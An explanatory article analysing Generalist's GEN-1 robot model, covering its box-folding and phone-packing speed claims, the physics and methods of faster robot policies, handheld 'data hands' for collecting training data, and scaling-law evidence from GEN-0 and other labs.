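Generalist measured GEN-1 folding a cardboard box in 12.1 seconds. GEN-0 and π0, a model that the rival company Physical Intelligence released in October 2024, each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Physical Intelligence's newer π\*0.6 also took about 34 seconds, but on a similar rather than identical box. GEN-1 packs a phone into a case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

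The ratio for boxes is also 2.8, so the "3x" in the announcement is 2.8 rounded up. Generalist published no times for the other four jobs. This Week in Robotic Learning points out that the box task is the only one on which GEN-1 is compared directly with another company's model. For phones, the "state of the art" that GEN-1 beat was Generalist's own GEN-0.

Generalist doesn't say whether 12.1 seconds is an average over many folds or the time of one good fold. If a typical fold took 14 seconds, for example, the speedup would drop to 2.4 times, which is still large but no longer rounds to three.

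### What the clock leaves out

Generalist times only the folding, from when the robot touches the box to fold it until the fold is complete. This makes the comparison fairer, because robots in different videos fetch their cardboard and put away their boxes in different ways. But a working robot has to do those things too, so at 12.1 seconds per fold, almost 300 boxes an hour is the most it could produce. The launch post doesn't give the length of the 200-box run, which would show the full cycle time.

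The other steps can take much longer than the folding. In *π\*0.6*, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), robots had to pick up a flat sheet, build the box, label it and place it in a crate within 600 seconds. Sometimes the sheets stuck together, and the robot had to put the extra ones back. The company's web post on the model, also called *π\*0.6* (2025), plots results on a scale that ends at 16 finished boxes an hour, so each finished box took at least 225 seconds on average, including time lost to failures. If folding took 34 of those seconds, cutting it to 12 would shorten the cycle by a tenth at most.

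On the other hand, completion times exclude failed attempts, which makes GEN-1's lead look smaller than it is. If an attempt takes $T$ seconds and succeeds with probability $p$, and failures last as long as successes, the robot needs $T/p$ seconds on average for each good item. The table combines Generalist's times with its success rates, which assumes that both describe the same policies.

| | Folding a box | Packing a phone |
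|---|---|---|
| GEN-0, seconds per attempt | about 34 | about 43 |
| GEN-1, seconds per attempt | 12.1 | 15.5 |
| Speed-up per attempt | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| GEN-0, seconds per success | 42 | 70 |
| GEN-1, seconds per success | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| Speed-up per success | 3.4 | 4.5 |

For a customer who wants packed phones, the 4.5 is the more useful figure, although it too leaves out fetching and putting away.

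### Why a robot can't just play its movements faster

Suppose that a robot has folded a box successfully and that $x(t)$ is the position of its hand at each moment. If it repeats the movement $k$ times as fast, the hand follows the path $x(kt)$, with this velocity and acceleration:

$$\frac{d}{dt}x(kt) = k\,x'(kt), \qquad \frac{d^2}{dt^2}x(kt) = k^2\,x''(kt)$$

At 2.8 times the speed, accelerations are about 7.8 times as large ($2.8^2 = 7.84$). Force is mass times acceleration, so speeding up or slowing down the same load also takes about 7.8 times the force. A grip that used to hold the cardboard may then let it slip.

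The arm itself can also limit speed. *Realtime-VLA V2* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the robotics company Dexmal made learned policies run faster. They found that robot arms can usually reach high speeds but don't tolerate abrupt acceleration, and that popular lightweight arms become unstable. The shaking then shows up in the camera images, which makes the policy's next movements worse. Their software keeps the policy's path but changes the timing along it to spread short bursts of acceleration over a longer stretch.

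Gravity and friction stay the same however fast the robot moves. If a gripper pushes a box along a table at 20 centimetres per second and then stops, the box slides about 7 millimetres further (assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3). At 2.8 times the speed, it slides more than 5 centimetres, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. A slow robot can mostly assume that objects stay where it leaves them, but that assumption becomes less reliable as speeds increase. Generalist describes this as the world becoming less "quasi-static".

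Moving faster also blurs the robot's camera images and makes delays matter more, because the robot has less time to react. At 2.8 times the speed, anything moving during a camera's exposure leaves a smear 2.8 times as long. On their own robot, Yang and colleagues measured 33 milliseconds between an image's timestamp and its arrival, 50 milliseconds of delay in the joint readings, and 150 milliseconds between a command and the arm's movement. With that last delay, a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second is 3 centimetres behind its target. At 56 centimetres per second it is more than 8 centimetres behind, enough to miss a flap. The team compensated by sending the arm exaggerated commands, which its slow response turned into roughly the intended movement.

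In a test of where higher speed causes failures, a shirt-folding policy ran at one, two and three times its normal speed, and an operator stepped in whenever it failed. The operator stepped in far more often at high speed, mostly while the policy was folding the two sleeves. A sleeve slips unless the robot moves precisely and at a particular speed. Most of the rest of the job could run at three or even four times normal speed, so a single speed would be either too fast for the sleeves or needlessly slow for most of the other steps.

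### How a policy becomes faster than its demonstrations

A policy that imitates people also imitates their pace. According to *RePace* (2026), a paper on speeding up demonstrations, even experienced operators move a robot cautiously to avoid mistakes, so the policy can be slow even in open space. Generalist says teleoperation is slow because the operator can't feel the forces, the robot responds late, and the work is hard to see.

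One remedy is to edit the demonstrations before training. If engineers keep only every second frame of a recording, the hand moves twice as far between frames, and the policy learns to move about twice as fast. *VOLT* (2026) uses the video to identify the parts of a demonstration that can safely go faster, and speeds up only those. In its experiments, this kept success rates higher than speeding up a finished policy. *RePace* chooses a speed-up by weighing the number of steps it saves against how much it changes the images and commands the policy learns from.

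Yang and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained a second model to control its speed. An operator watched the robot and used a throttle to speed it up when things looked safe and slow it down before a likely failure. Each night the team trained the speed model on that day's throttle settings, so the robot was already faster when the operator started the next day. On three tasks, including one with a margin of about 0.2 millimetres, the robot came close to the speed of a person working at a comfortable pace with similar, robot-like movements.

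A robot can also find faster movements by practising. Amin and colleagues trained π\*0.6 with reinforcement learning, using a reward of −1 for every time step and a large extra penalty for failing. The robot acts 50 times a second, so a successful 34-second attempt would score about −1,700 and a 12-second attempt about −600. Training favours actions that bring the end of the task closer than expected, even if no person demonstrated them. The penalty for failing keeps the robot from rushing and spoiling the job.

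In their T-shirt and shorts task, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased the number of items folded per hour. After both rounds, the robot folded 50% more items per hour than it had before practice. Box assembly got worse at first, then reached twice its original output after the second round.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the clearest example of a robot becoming faster than its human demonstrators. In it, a robot practised plugging in an Ethernet cable. The median attempt took about 4.6 seconds (228 time steps at 50 steps a second) before practice and 1.3 seconds (66 steps) afterwards, compared with 2.9 seconds (146 steps) for a person teleoperating the robot. The attempt times cover only the insertion, which is the hardest few seconds of the job. After practice, half of the robot's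 attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations. The robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data, though the session took two hours because of resets and other overhead.

Practice can save time without making the arm move much faster. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Ethernet experiment, notes that robots often pause and retry during precise work. Suppose that GEN-0 spent 12 of its 34 seconds per box on hesitation and repeated grasps. A policy without them would need to move only 1.8 times as fast to finish in 12.1 seconds, and accelerations would rise about 3.3-fold instead of 7.8-fold. Generalist doesn't break down its times this way, so it is unclear how much of GEN-1's gain comes from faster movement and how much from fewer pauses and retries.

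### What made GEN-1 fast

Generalist gives three reasons for GEN-1's speed. First, the model learns from its own experience, which lets it work faster than its demonstrations. Second, it uses a newer version of Harmonic Reasoning, Generalist's method for sensing and acting in parallel. Third, its pretraining data shows people doing many kinds of tasks at natural speed, because data hands don't slow people down the way teleoperation does. Generalist argues that the model learns from this data how objects behave when they move fast, and can apply that knowledge to new tasks.

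Generalist hasn't published how much each of these contributed, which would require removing them one at a time and measuring the speed again. GEN-0 also learned from data hands, yet it took as long to fold a box as π0, whose robot data came from teleoperation. Natural-speed pretraining therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a robot fast, at least at GEN-0's scale. It may still make fast practice possible, because a robot that has already learned something about how cardboard behaves at speed should fail less often while it learns to work faster.

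Practice with a reward for speed doesn't seem to be enough either, because π\*0.6 practiced with one and still took about 34 seconds. This comparison is weaker, since the box was different and the arms may have been too. GEN-1's speed most likely depends on a combination of causes, in which case there may be no meaningful way to say how much each contributed.

The arms and their low-level controls probably helped as well. Generalist's launch post mentions work to make its controls smoother and more precise, and smoothness matters at high speed. Elite Robots advertises "3x Trajectory Acceleration" from the jitter-free control of its arms. Yang and colleagues found that their lightweight arm was near its physical limits for most of a sped-up shirt fold, so a better policy could have saved little more time there. The same policy could well be slower on a cheaper arm, so a customer who expects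 12-second boxes should ask which arm Generalist used.

### The record since April

As of early December 2026, 12.1 seconds appears to be the fastest published time for a general-purpose robot model folding this kind of box. Generalist hasn't announced a faster one. Its August post on GEN-1.5 gives no times for boxes or phones and focuses on how quickly the model learns a new task rather than how fast it performs one. Physical Intelligence released its π0.7 model two weeks after GEN-1 and opened its latest models to outside developers in October, but its summaries of these releases don't include a box-folding time.

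Other companies have reported speed-ups on similar work. In September the robotics company XYZ cut the time its robot takes to fold clothes from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate at the higher speed, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). The company attributed the gain to improvements in everything from the model's computations to the control of the arm. The times for clothes and boxes can't be compared directly, but XYZ's roughly twofold speed-up is only somewhat smaller than GEN-1's 2.8-fold one.

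Other teams also achieved speed-ups of about three times in spring 2026. Xu and colleagues did so on the hardest part of some of their tasks, and Dexmal's robot ran parts of its shirt fold at triple speed. GEN-1 stands out more for combining its speed with a 99% success rate over a whole box fold, since robots usually fail more often when they go faster.

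## Where does the training data come from?

Generalist had to organise the recording of GEN-1's pretraining data itself, because no large store of recorded hand movements existed.

### No equivalent of web text

Training data was easier to get for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, so developers had room to increase their training data about a thousandfold. Text also needs little preparation, because a developer can cut off a passage anywhere and use the next word as the right answer.

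A robot model needs examples that pair what a hand or gripper sensed with how it then moved. People make such movements all day, but almost nobody records them. Rob Toews of Radical Ventures, which led Generalist's funding round in June 2026, said there was "no internet of robotic data" (Quartz, 2026). Toews has a financial interest in the company, but others in the industry agree. At the end of November, the founders of Dexory, which makes warehouse robots, told Lichtenberg (2026) that physical AI was "a thousand percent" behind digital AI for lack of data, though that number isn't a measurement.

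### What each kind of data records

Teleoperation data comes from the robot itself, so it closely matches what the robot can do. Potter considers this the method's main advantage. The main drawback is cost. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper from Simple AI on a portable recording device, cites the AgiBot World dataset, which took 100 two-armed humanoid robots and a purpose-built hall of 4,000 square metres to collect 2,976 hours of data, or about 30 hours per robot. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training.

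A simulator gives engineers the exact position of every object and can run day and night without a robot. But its data is only as good as its model of physics, and friction, cardboard and cloth are hard to simulate well. Generalist used no simulation data to pretrain GEN-1.5.

Ordinary video is plentiful and shows people working at natural speed. But a video of someone folding a box doesn't include measurements of how their hands moved, so researchers have to estimate the movement from the images. Human hands also don't look or move like grippers. Rhoda AI trains on public videos anyway, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*, and raised $450 million in March 2026. Barry told Automated that Generalist could also use video to supplement recordings that are much closer to what a robot will see.

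Those recordings come from devices that people hold or wear. The person works with a gripper like the robot's that isn't attached to a robot, so the device can record the gripper's movement directly and the person can take it anywhere. Because the rest of the robot is missing, the data doesn't show whether a particular arm could reach as far as the person did, or how long it would take to respond to a command.

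Robots already at work could also supply data. Barry said Generalist had started on this, but that many warehouses barely have an internet connection and customers generally see no reason to help train a supplier's robot. He thinks customers will help if they can see each batch of data improve their own system.

### From a hand movement to a robot movement

The best-documented device of this kind is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the device's full design, so readers can trace a movement from the person's hand to the robot.

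The person holds a 3D-printed gripper with two soft fingers and closes it by pulling a trigger. The only sensor is a GoPro camera mounted on the gripper, with a 155-degree fisheye lens. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera, so a small mirror on each side reflects the same objects from another angle. The gripper weighs 780 grams. Its parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost $298.

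Software then works out the gripper's path from the video by tracking how fixed points in the room shift from frame to frame. Video alone leaves the scale uncertain, because a short movement past nearby objects can look the same as a long movement past distant ones. The GoPro's motion sensors provide the scale and briefly keep the tracking going when the picture is blurred or the camera sees only a bare table.

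The software also measures the gap between the fingers, using markers printed on them. Because the fingers are soft, this indirectly records force. If a person squeezes a cup, the fingers bend and the gripper closes a little further than the width of the cup. A robot with the same fingers can squeeze about as hard by closing to the same gap.

The path still describes one person's movements in one room. To make it usable elsewhere, Chi and colleagues express each movement relative to where the gripper is at that moment. If the matrix $T_t$ describes the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$, the movement to a point $k$ steps later is

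$$A_k = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+k}$$

In words, this might be "four centimetres forward and a slight turn to the left". If somebody moves the whole scene across the room, both matrices are multiplied by the same transformation $G$, which cancels out:

$$(G\,T_t)^{-1}(G\,T_{t+k}) = T_t^{-1}\,G^{-1}G\,T_{t+k} = A_k$$

The policy outputs a path for the gripper, and the arm's own controller calculates the joint angles. The policy therefore doesn't need the position of the robot's base or the number of joints in its arm as input. Before training, engineers who know which arm they will use can remove any demonstrations it couldn't copy.

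The researchers put the same fingers on the robot and mounted a camera in the same place, so its view looks almost the same as in the human recordings. The last problem is that the robot has delays that the human recordings don't. Chi and colleagues measured these delays, realigned the sensor data and sent commands early. With varied training data, their policy succeeded 70% of the time with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

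UMI has weaknesses that later devices try to fix. According to *HiFi-UMI*, its tracking drifts during long recordings, and its software has to reconstruct the distance between the two grippers from overlapping camera views. These errors do the most harm when both hands work together, as in folding a box. Simple AI's device tracks both hands from cameras on the person's head and triggers every sensor with one shared signal. It locates the grippers to within about 3 millimetres.

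### Generalist's own device

Barry describes Generalist's data as "UMI-style", and Mitchell calls the UMI paper the foundation of the company. The idea is older than the paper, though. Barry said the founders had known about this way of collecting data since around 2018, when Florence made a video of it, and that Zeng had written several papers on similar techniques. They didn't know what to do with so much data in 2018, but by 2024 they had learned how to use it from the example of language models.

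Generalist has published much less about its data hands than Chi and colleagues did about UMI. The device is light and cheap enough to make in the thousands. People can wear one on each hand, and Barry calls them gloves, though Ars Technica's "pincers" better describes what they do. Generalist also says that "the force feedback is there", meaning that people can feel what they are gripping, but the device doesn't necessarily measure the force.

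The company doesn't appear to have published the device's weight, price, number of cameras or tracking accuracy, so it is hard to say whether it drifts like UMI. GEN-1's phone packing suggests that the recordings are fairly precise, but the hour of robot data for each task could also correct some of their errors.

Barry said Generalist spent its first year almost entirely on collecting data. It built robots that year only to check that the recordings transferred to them, because half a million hours of useless data would have been "a disaster".

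### Half a million hours

In November 2025, Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of sites and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By early April 2026, the total was over 500,000 hours. That increase of 230,000 hours in about 21 weeks is roughly 11,000 a week, consistent with the earlier rate. In its July post on new end effectors, Generalist still gave the total as "more than half a million", although at that pace it would have passed 600,000. The company may not have updated the number.

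It would take 57 years to play 500,000 hours of data without a break. That many hours is about 170 times as much as AgiBot World and 25 times the 20,000 hours that Simple AI has collected with its own device. The July total included data from the roughly 9,000 variations of grippers and tools, but Generalist expects its standard two-finger grippers to matter more than most of the others, much as English does in language models.

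The volume of data made it hard to move. In November, Generalist described compressing "dozens of petabytes". If that means at least 24 petabytes for the 270,000 hours, an hour of recording takes up almost 90 gigabytes before compression, and a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would take about ten hours to upload it. Generalist built its own upload machines and had dedicated internet lines laid.

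### Is teleoperation data worse?

Generalist argues that teleoperation is not only costly but also breaks the link between feeling and reacting. When a bag of rice starts to slip, a person tightens their grip without thinking. Teleoperators can't react like this, so they plan each movement deliberately, and the robot learns to move in the same stiff way. Speeding up the recording doesn't help much, because dropped objects still fall at their normal speed when the robot moves faster.

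Generalist says that people using data hands stop thinking about the devices after a few minutes and start to react by reflex. People have used them to knit, peel potatoes and paint miniatures. The company hopes that models trained on these reflexes will acquire what it calls *physical commonsense*, a learned feel for forces and contact.

The argument is plausible, but teleoperation has worked better than it suggests. Generalist acknowledges that the earlier general-purpose models with success rates above 90% relied on teleoperation. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out that Physical Intelligence, which uses teleoperation, has a model that folded varied laundry in a home it had never seen, and considers this probably more impressive than GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts. Slow demonstrations don't have to limit a robot's speed permanently either, since Physical Intelligence's cable-plugging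 robot became faster than its teleoperators through practice.

Two studies from 2026 compared these kinds of data directly. *TouchBridge*, which converts human demonstrations into robot training data, fine-tuned Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model on 60 demonstrations per task. The policies succeeded 72.5% of the time with human data and 77.5% with teleoperated data. Simple AI ran a similar comparison on three models. Handheld data did 2.5 percentage points worse than teleoperation on one, 3.1 points better on another and 0.6 points worse on the third.

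Simple AI was testing its own device, but it fixed the test procedure in advance. It also put its device at a disadvantage by collecting the teleoperation data in the room where it tested the robots and the other data elsewhere. The 960 attempts amount to 160 for each combination of model and data, which is enough to rule out a huge difference, but chance could still hide a real gap of up to about ten percentage points. The two kinds of data also had different numbers of demonstrations.

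Policies trained on teleoperation data didn't do clearly worse in these tests, as they should have if teleoperation lost something essential. However, the tests measured success, and Generalist's argument applies more to speed and recovery. They also covered only task-specific training, whereas GEN-1 uses human data mainly for pretraining. For now, the strongest reason to prefer data hands is that people can use them to collect far more data in far more places. *TouchBridge* also found human demonstrations substantially faster to record.

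### What "no robot data" means

Generalist says in its launch post that it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 "without any robot data", meaning only on recordings of people.

The GEN-0 post from November seems to contradict this, since it refers to the company's "robot data operations" and a network of thousands of "data collection devices and robots". Part of the confusion comes from the term "robot data", which Generalist then used loosely for any data meant for training robots. The robots had other uses, such as testing and collecting data for particular tasks. Generalist had more than 550 hours of task data for GEN-0, separate from the pretraining data, and robots may have recorded some or all of it.

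This is the most likely explanation, though Generalist hasn't said so. The April statement is explicit and covers GEN-0 by name, so it should carry more weight than an ambiguous phrase from five months earlier.

### Which recordings help most

Generalist claims that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. In the GEN-0 post, it compared models pretrained on eight datasets from three partner organisations. For some datasets, people recorded specific tasks, for others they did whatever they liked, and the rest were in between. Generalist then fine-tuned each model on ten sets of long tasks and measured how well the model predicted the movements in recordings it hadn't seen.

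It used two measures. The *prediction error* is the squared distance between the recorded movement $a^\star$ and the predicted movement $\hat{a}$. The *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence* also takes into account how varied the model's movements are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\big[\log q(a) - \log p(a)\big]$$

Here $q$ describes the movements the model produces, and $p$ is centred on the recorded movement. The divergence rises if the model's movements stray from the recording and falls if they are more varied. A model with a high prediction error but a low divergence probably has several ways of doing the same thing. Generalist says this can help with later reinforcement learning, while low values on both measures are better for ordinary fine-tuning.

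The table gives the results for the dexterity tasks, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better in both columns.

| Pretraining dataset | Prediction error | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Partner A, specific tasks | 3.08 | 2.01 |
| Partner A, in between | 3.06 | 1.89 |
| Partner A, anything | 3.06 | 1.98 |
| Partner A, in between and anything | 3.16 | 1.84 |
| Partner B, specific tasks | 3.03 | 1.89 |
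| Partner B, in between ("Objs") | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Partner B, in between ("Skills") | 3.02 | 1.83 |
| Partner C, anything | 3.06 | 1.92 |

The highest prediction error is only about 5% above the lowest. Two datasets from the same partner, labelled "Objs" and "Skills", differ by most of that amount, so what people record seems to matter at least as much as which organisation they work for. But Generalist doesn't explain the labels, and it gives no robot success rates for these eight models.

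The comparison also can't show that quality matters more than volume, because Generalist doesn't say how many hours each dataset contains. The company bases that claim on its large-scale experiments in general and gives the table as one example. *HiFi-UMI* offers some independent evidence that diversity matters. Pretraining on 4,000 hours of handheld data raised one model's success rate on a real robot by 18.1 percentage points, and the benefit depended more on whether the data covered the right kind of physical interaction than on whether it included the same objects.

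Robots can also learn bad habits from the data. Barry said that some of Generalist's robots learned to miss an object before picking it up, because the people who recorded the task had often missed and tried again. This is awkward for Generalist because it values recordings of people recovering from mistakes, which also contain the mistakes. Barry said the company was still learning how to keep the recoveries and remove the mistakes without throwing away the whole dataset.

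### The people who wear the devices

At first, Generalist mailed devices to people and asked them to do their laundry or any other task they could think of. Many were confused and said no. Recruiting people became easier once the company could show videos of robots that had learned from the data. Generalist also brought people into its offices, and it now works with partners in several countries who train their own workers to use the devices.

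Some people wear data hands during their normal job and get extra pay for it. Others are paid just to wear them and do as they please, often at home. Barry said the company is "very, very upfront" that the recordings train robots, which might one day do the same work. He said some people were less keen on that, but he had expected a much bigger problem. This is the employer's account, and there seems to be no published reporting that quotes Generalist's data workers. The company hasn't published its pay rates.

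Similar data collection is spreading quickly elsewhere. Companies in China are recruiting large numbers of people to record themselves with sensors and head-mounted cameras (Zhou, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, June 2026). The startup Memories.ai has a platform on which gig workers film their work from their own point of view (Shao, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026). The company says three leading AI labs are among its customers.

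Video of someone doing laundry also shows their home, and perhaps other people in it. The New York company Shift offered to clean apartments for free if it could film the whole job and send the video to its German parent company, MicroAGI. Generalist's posts about its models don't explain what happens to faces, documents or bystanders in its recordings, or whether people can have their data deleted.

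## What did GEN-0 show about more data and larger models?

Recording half a million hours of manual work makes sense only if a model keeps improving as its dataset grows. Generalist tested this with GEN-0 and reported in November 2025 that larger models and larger pretraining datasets both reduced errors. It also reported that a simple formula, called a *scaling law*, described how fast the errors fell as the data grew. A company can fit a scaling law to a few small experiments and estimate how well a model would perform with a much larger dataset before paying for the data.

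### An error score that needs no robot

Robot tests are slow, so Generalist relied mostly on *next-action prediction error*. The model receives the camera images and other sensor data from one moment in a recording that it hasn't trained on, and predicts the next movement. As in Generalist's comparison of datasets, the error is the squared distance between the recorded movement $a_i^\star$ and the prediction $\hat{a}_i$, averaged over $N$ moments:

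$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i^\star - \hat{a}_i \rVert^2$$

Suppose a person moved the gripper 4 centimetres forward, and the model predicted 3 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre to the left. The prediction is off by 1 centimetre in each direction, so the squared error is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

### Small models stopped improving

Generalist compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. During pretraining, it measured their errors on a long task that it had kept out of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model's error soon stopped falling, while the two larger models continued to improve.

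Generalist likens this to *ossification*, a term Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. Pretraining usually helped, but when there was plenty of Python to learn from, the smallest models did better if they trained on Python alone. The researchers suggested that pretraining had left the weights in a bad starting position, from which the small models couldn't fully recover.

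GEN-0's experiment doesn't establish the same thing. Hernandez and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch, whereas Generalist showed that a small model stopped improving during pretraining. A simpler explanation is that a billion parameters were too few to capture so much data. Either way, the remedy is a larger model. But Generalist also suggests that physical skill may need more computation than abstract reasoning, because language models had ossified at around ten million parameters and its robot model at around a billion. If the robot model was simply too small for its data, those two numbers measure different things, and comparing them does little to support that conclusion.

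The results cover only three sizes, so it is also hard to say where between 1 and 6 billion parameters the problem disappears. The closest later experiment is in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), for which the Chinese company Xiaomi also pretrained models on recordings from handheld grippers. It pretrained three models on the same 20,000 hours of recordings, then trained them further on robot data. Their success rates on household tasks in unfamiliar places were 61% for the model with about 2 billion parameters, 75% for the one with 5 billion and 79% for the one with 10 billion. Prediction error depended more on the amount of data than on model size, and Xiaomi suggested that a few billion parameters might be enough for its dataset. GEN-0's dataset was more than 13 times as large, so a small model could well have had more difficulty with it.

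Larger models may also need fewer examples of a new task. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robot policies on vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The largest succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations, slightly better than the smallest after 50 (85.6%). But these models had already learned from images and text, and the larger ones had probably learned more about the world that way. The result is therefore only indirect support for Generalist, which trains almost all of its model from scratch on physical data.

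### More data reduced the error on every set of tasks

To test the effect of data, Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of its dataset. It then post-trained each version on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data led to a lower prediction error on all 16. Generalist describes the relationship with a power law:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

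Here $L$ is the prediction error after post-training, $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results for a set of tasks. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error. If the dataset grows $k$ times, the error shrinks by a factor of $k^{\alpha}$, so halving it requires

$$k^{\alpha} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

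The text of Generalist's post gives no value for either constant, so the exponents of 0.1 and 0.5 below are only illustrations. The exponent between them is the median that Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, calculated from 131 earlier experiments with different amounts of robot data. They measured how often robots failed rather than prediction error, so GEN-0's exponent could be quite different.

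| Exponent $\alpha$ | Data needed to halve the error | Fall in error when data grows from 270,000 to 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times as much | 6% |
| 0.217 | 24 times as much | 13% |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 27% |

Generalist uses its formula to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion movement sequences. Such predictions are risky far beyond the measured range. In the formula, the model's error approaches zero as the data grows. But some error will always remain, because people fold the same shirt in different ways and no model can predict which way someone will choose. Sartor and Thompson therefore added a constant to their formula for this remaining error.

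A formula can fit the measurements almost perfectly and still fail later. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video from people's head-mounted cameras. The error fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the hours:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

The numbers make sense only if $D$ is in thousands of hours. If the line continued, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours and then become negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. The researchers don't extrapolate beyond their data. *Motus2* (2026) found the same kind of straight line with stereo cameras, also up to 20,000 hours.

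### From lower error to working robots

Generalist also tested GEN-0 on real robots in blind A/B comparisons. With only 5.6 hours of task data, more pretraining led to higher average success rates. The best models used the full pretraining dataset and all of the task data (more than 550 hours), and reached success rates of "up to 99%" in certain cases. Different people collected the pretraining data and the task data in different places, so overlap between the two datasets couldn't have exposed the models to the test tasks during pretraining.

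GEN-0 could therefore already reach 99% on some tasks. GEN-1's results are notable because each needed only about an hour of robot data. The reduction in data is probably much smaller than 550 to 1, though, because the 550 hours covered 16 sets of tasks. If the hours were spread evenly, each set had about 34 hours, and the 5.6-hour experiments used about 21 minutes per set. Generalist compares the two models more directly in its GEN-1 post, reporting that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps.

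Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of saving for language models. They asked how much extra Python a model without pretraining would need to do as well as a pretrained one. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the answer was about 1,000 times as much as it had been given. When fine-tuning data was scarce, they found that

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

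Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of parameters, $k$ is a constant, and $D_T$ is the amount of extra Python data that pretraining replaced. Because the exponent on $D_F$ is small, cutting the fine-tuning data to a tenth reduces $D_T$ by only about a third. Pretraining compensates for most of the missing examples, and for more of them in a larger model. If robot models behave similarly, an hour of robot data with pretraining could be as useful as many hours without it. Generalist says it can calculate how much task data a given amount of pretraining replaces, but it hasn't published the figures.

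Other companies' robot tests support the claim that more training data improves performance. In Xiaomi's experiments, success rose from 26% without pretraining on movements to 53% with about 2,500 hours of it and 75% with 20,000. Zheng and colleagues gave their robots partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that performance was still improving at 20,000 hours of robot data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compared models trained on 300 to 30,000 hours and found that most skills improved overall, but some got worse at intermediate steps.

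Even if more data steadily reduces failures, reaching a 99% success rate takes far more of it. In Xiaomi's tests, eight times as much data reduced the failure rate from 47% to 25%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. If that trend continued, reducing the rate from 25% to 1% would take about 40,000 times as much data, or 800 million hours. This is a crude extrapolation, and Xiaomi's robots had to work in places they had never seen. But it suggests that pretraining data alone won't make robots reliable enough for a factory and that they also need training on the task itself.

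Precise tasks such as packing phones may need even more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations a policy needed for tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. The number grew more and more steeply as the required precision increased.

### Why a low error can mislead

When Generalist measures prediction error, the model always sees the recorded images, so even if it predicts a movement that is a centimetre off, the next image shows the gripper where the person put it. On a robot, that error would leave the gripper a centimetre off, which changes the next images and may make the next movement worse. The average error also weights every moment equally, although the few in which the fingers close on a washer matter far more than the many in which the arm moves through empty space.

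The worse of two policies can even have the lower prediction error. Suppose a mug stands in the gripper's way, and people pass 10 centimetres to the left of it half the time and 10 centimetres to the right the other half. A policy that always goes straight ahead hits the mug every time. It is always 10 centimetres from the recorded path, so its squared error is 100. A policy that chooses left or right at random never hits the mug. It matches the recording half the time and is 20 centimetres away the other half, so its average squared error is 200.

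This is why Generalist also uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the second measure in its comparison of datasets. To estimate it, the company draws several movements from the policy and centres a bell curve with a variance of 1 on each. It then compares the combined curves with a single bell curve centred on the recorded movement. If the mug example is scaled down so that the colliding policy has a prediction error of 0.003, about the same as GEN-0's, that policy has a divergence of 0.0015. The policy that goes around the mug has a divergence of only about 0.000005, so this measure correctly ranks it as the better of the two.

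The divergence alone isn't enough to judge a policy either. Generalist's way of estimating it gives a lower divergence to a policy that wavers slightly to either side of the right movement than to one that makes the movement exactly. A low divergence can therefore indicate useful alternatives or mere shakiness, and robot tests are needed to distinguish them.

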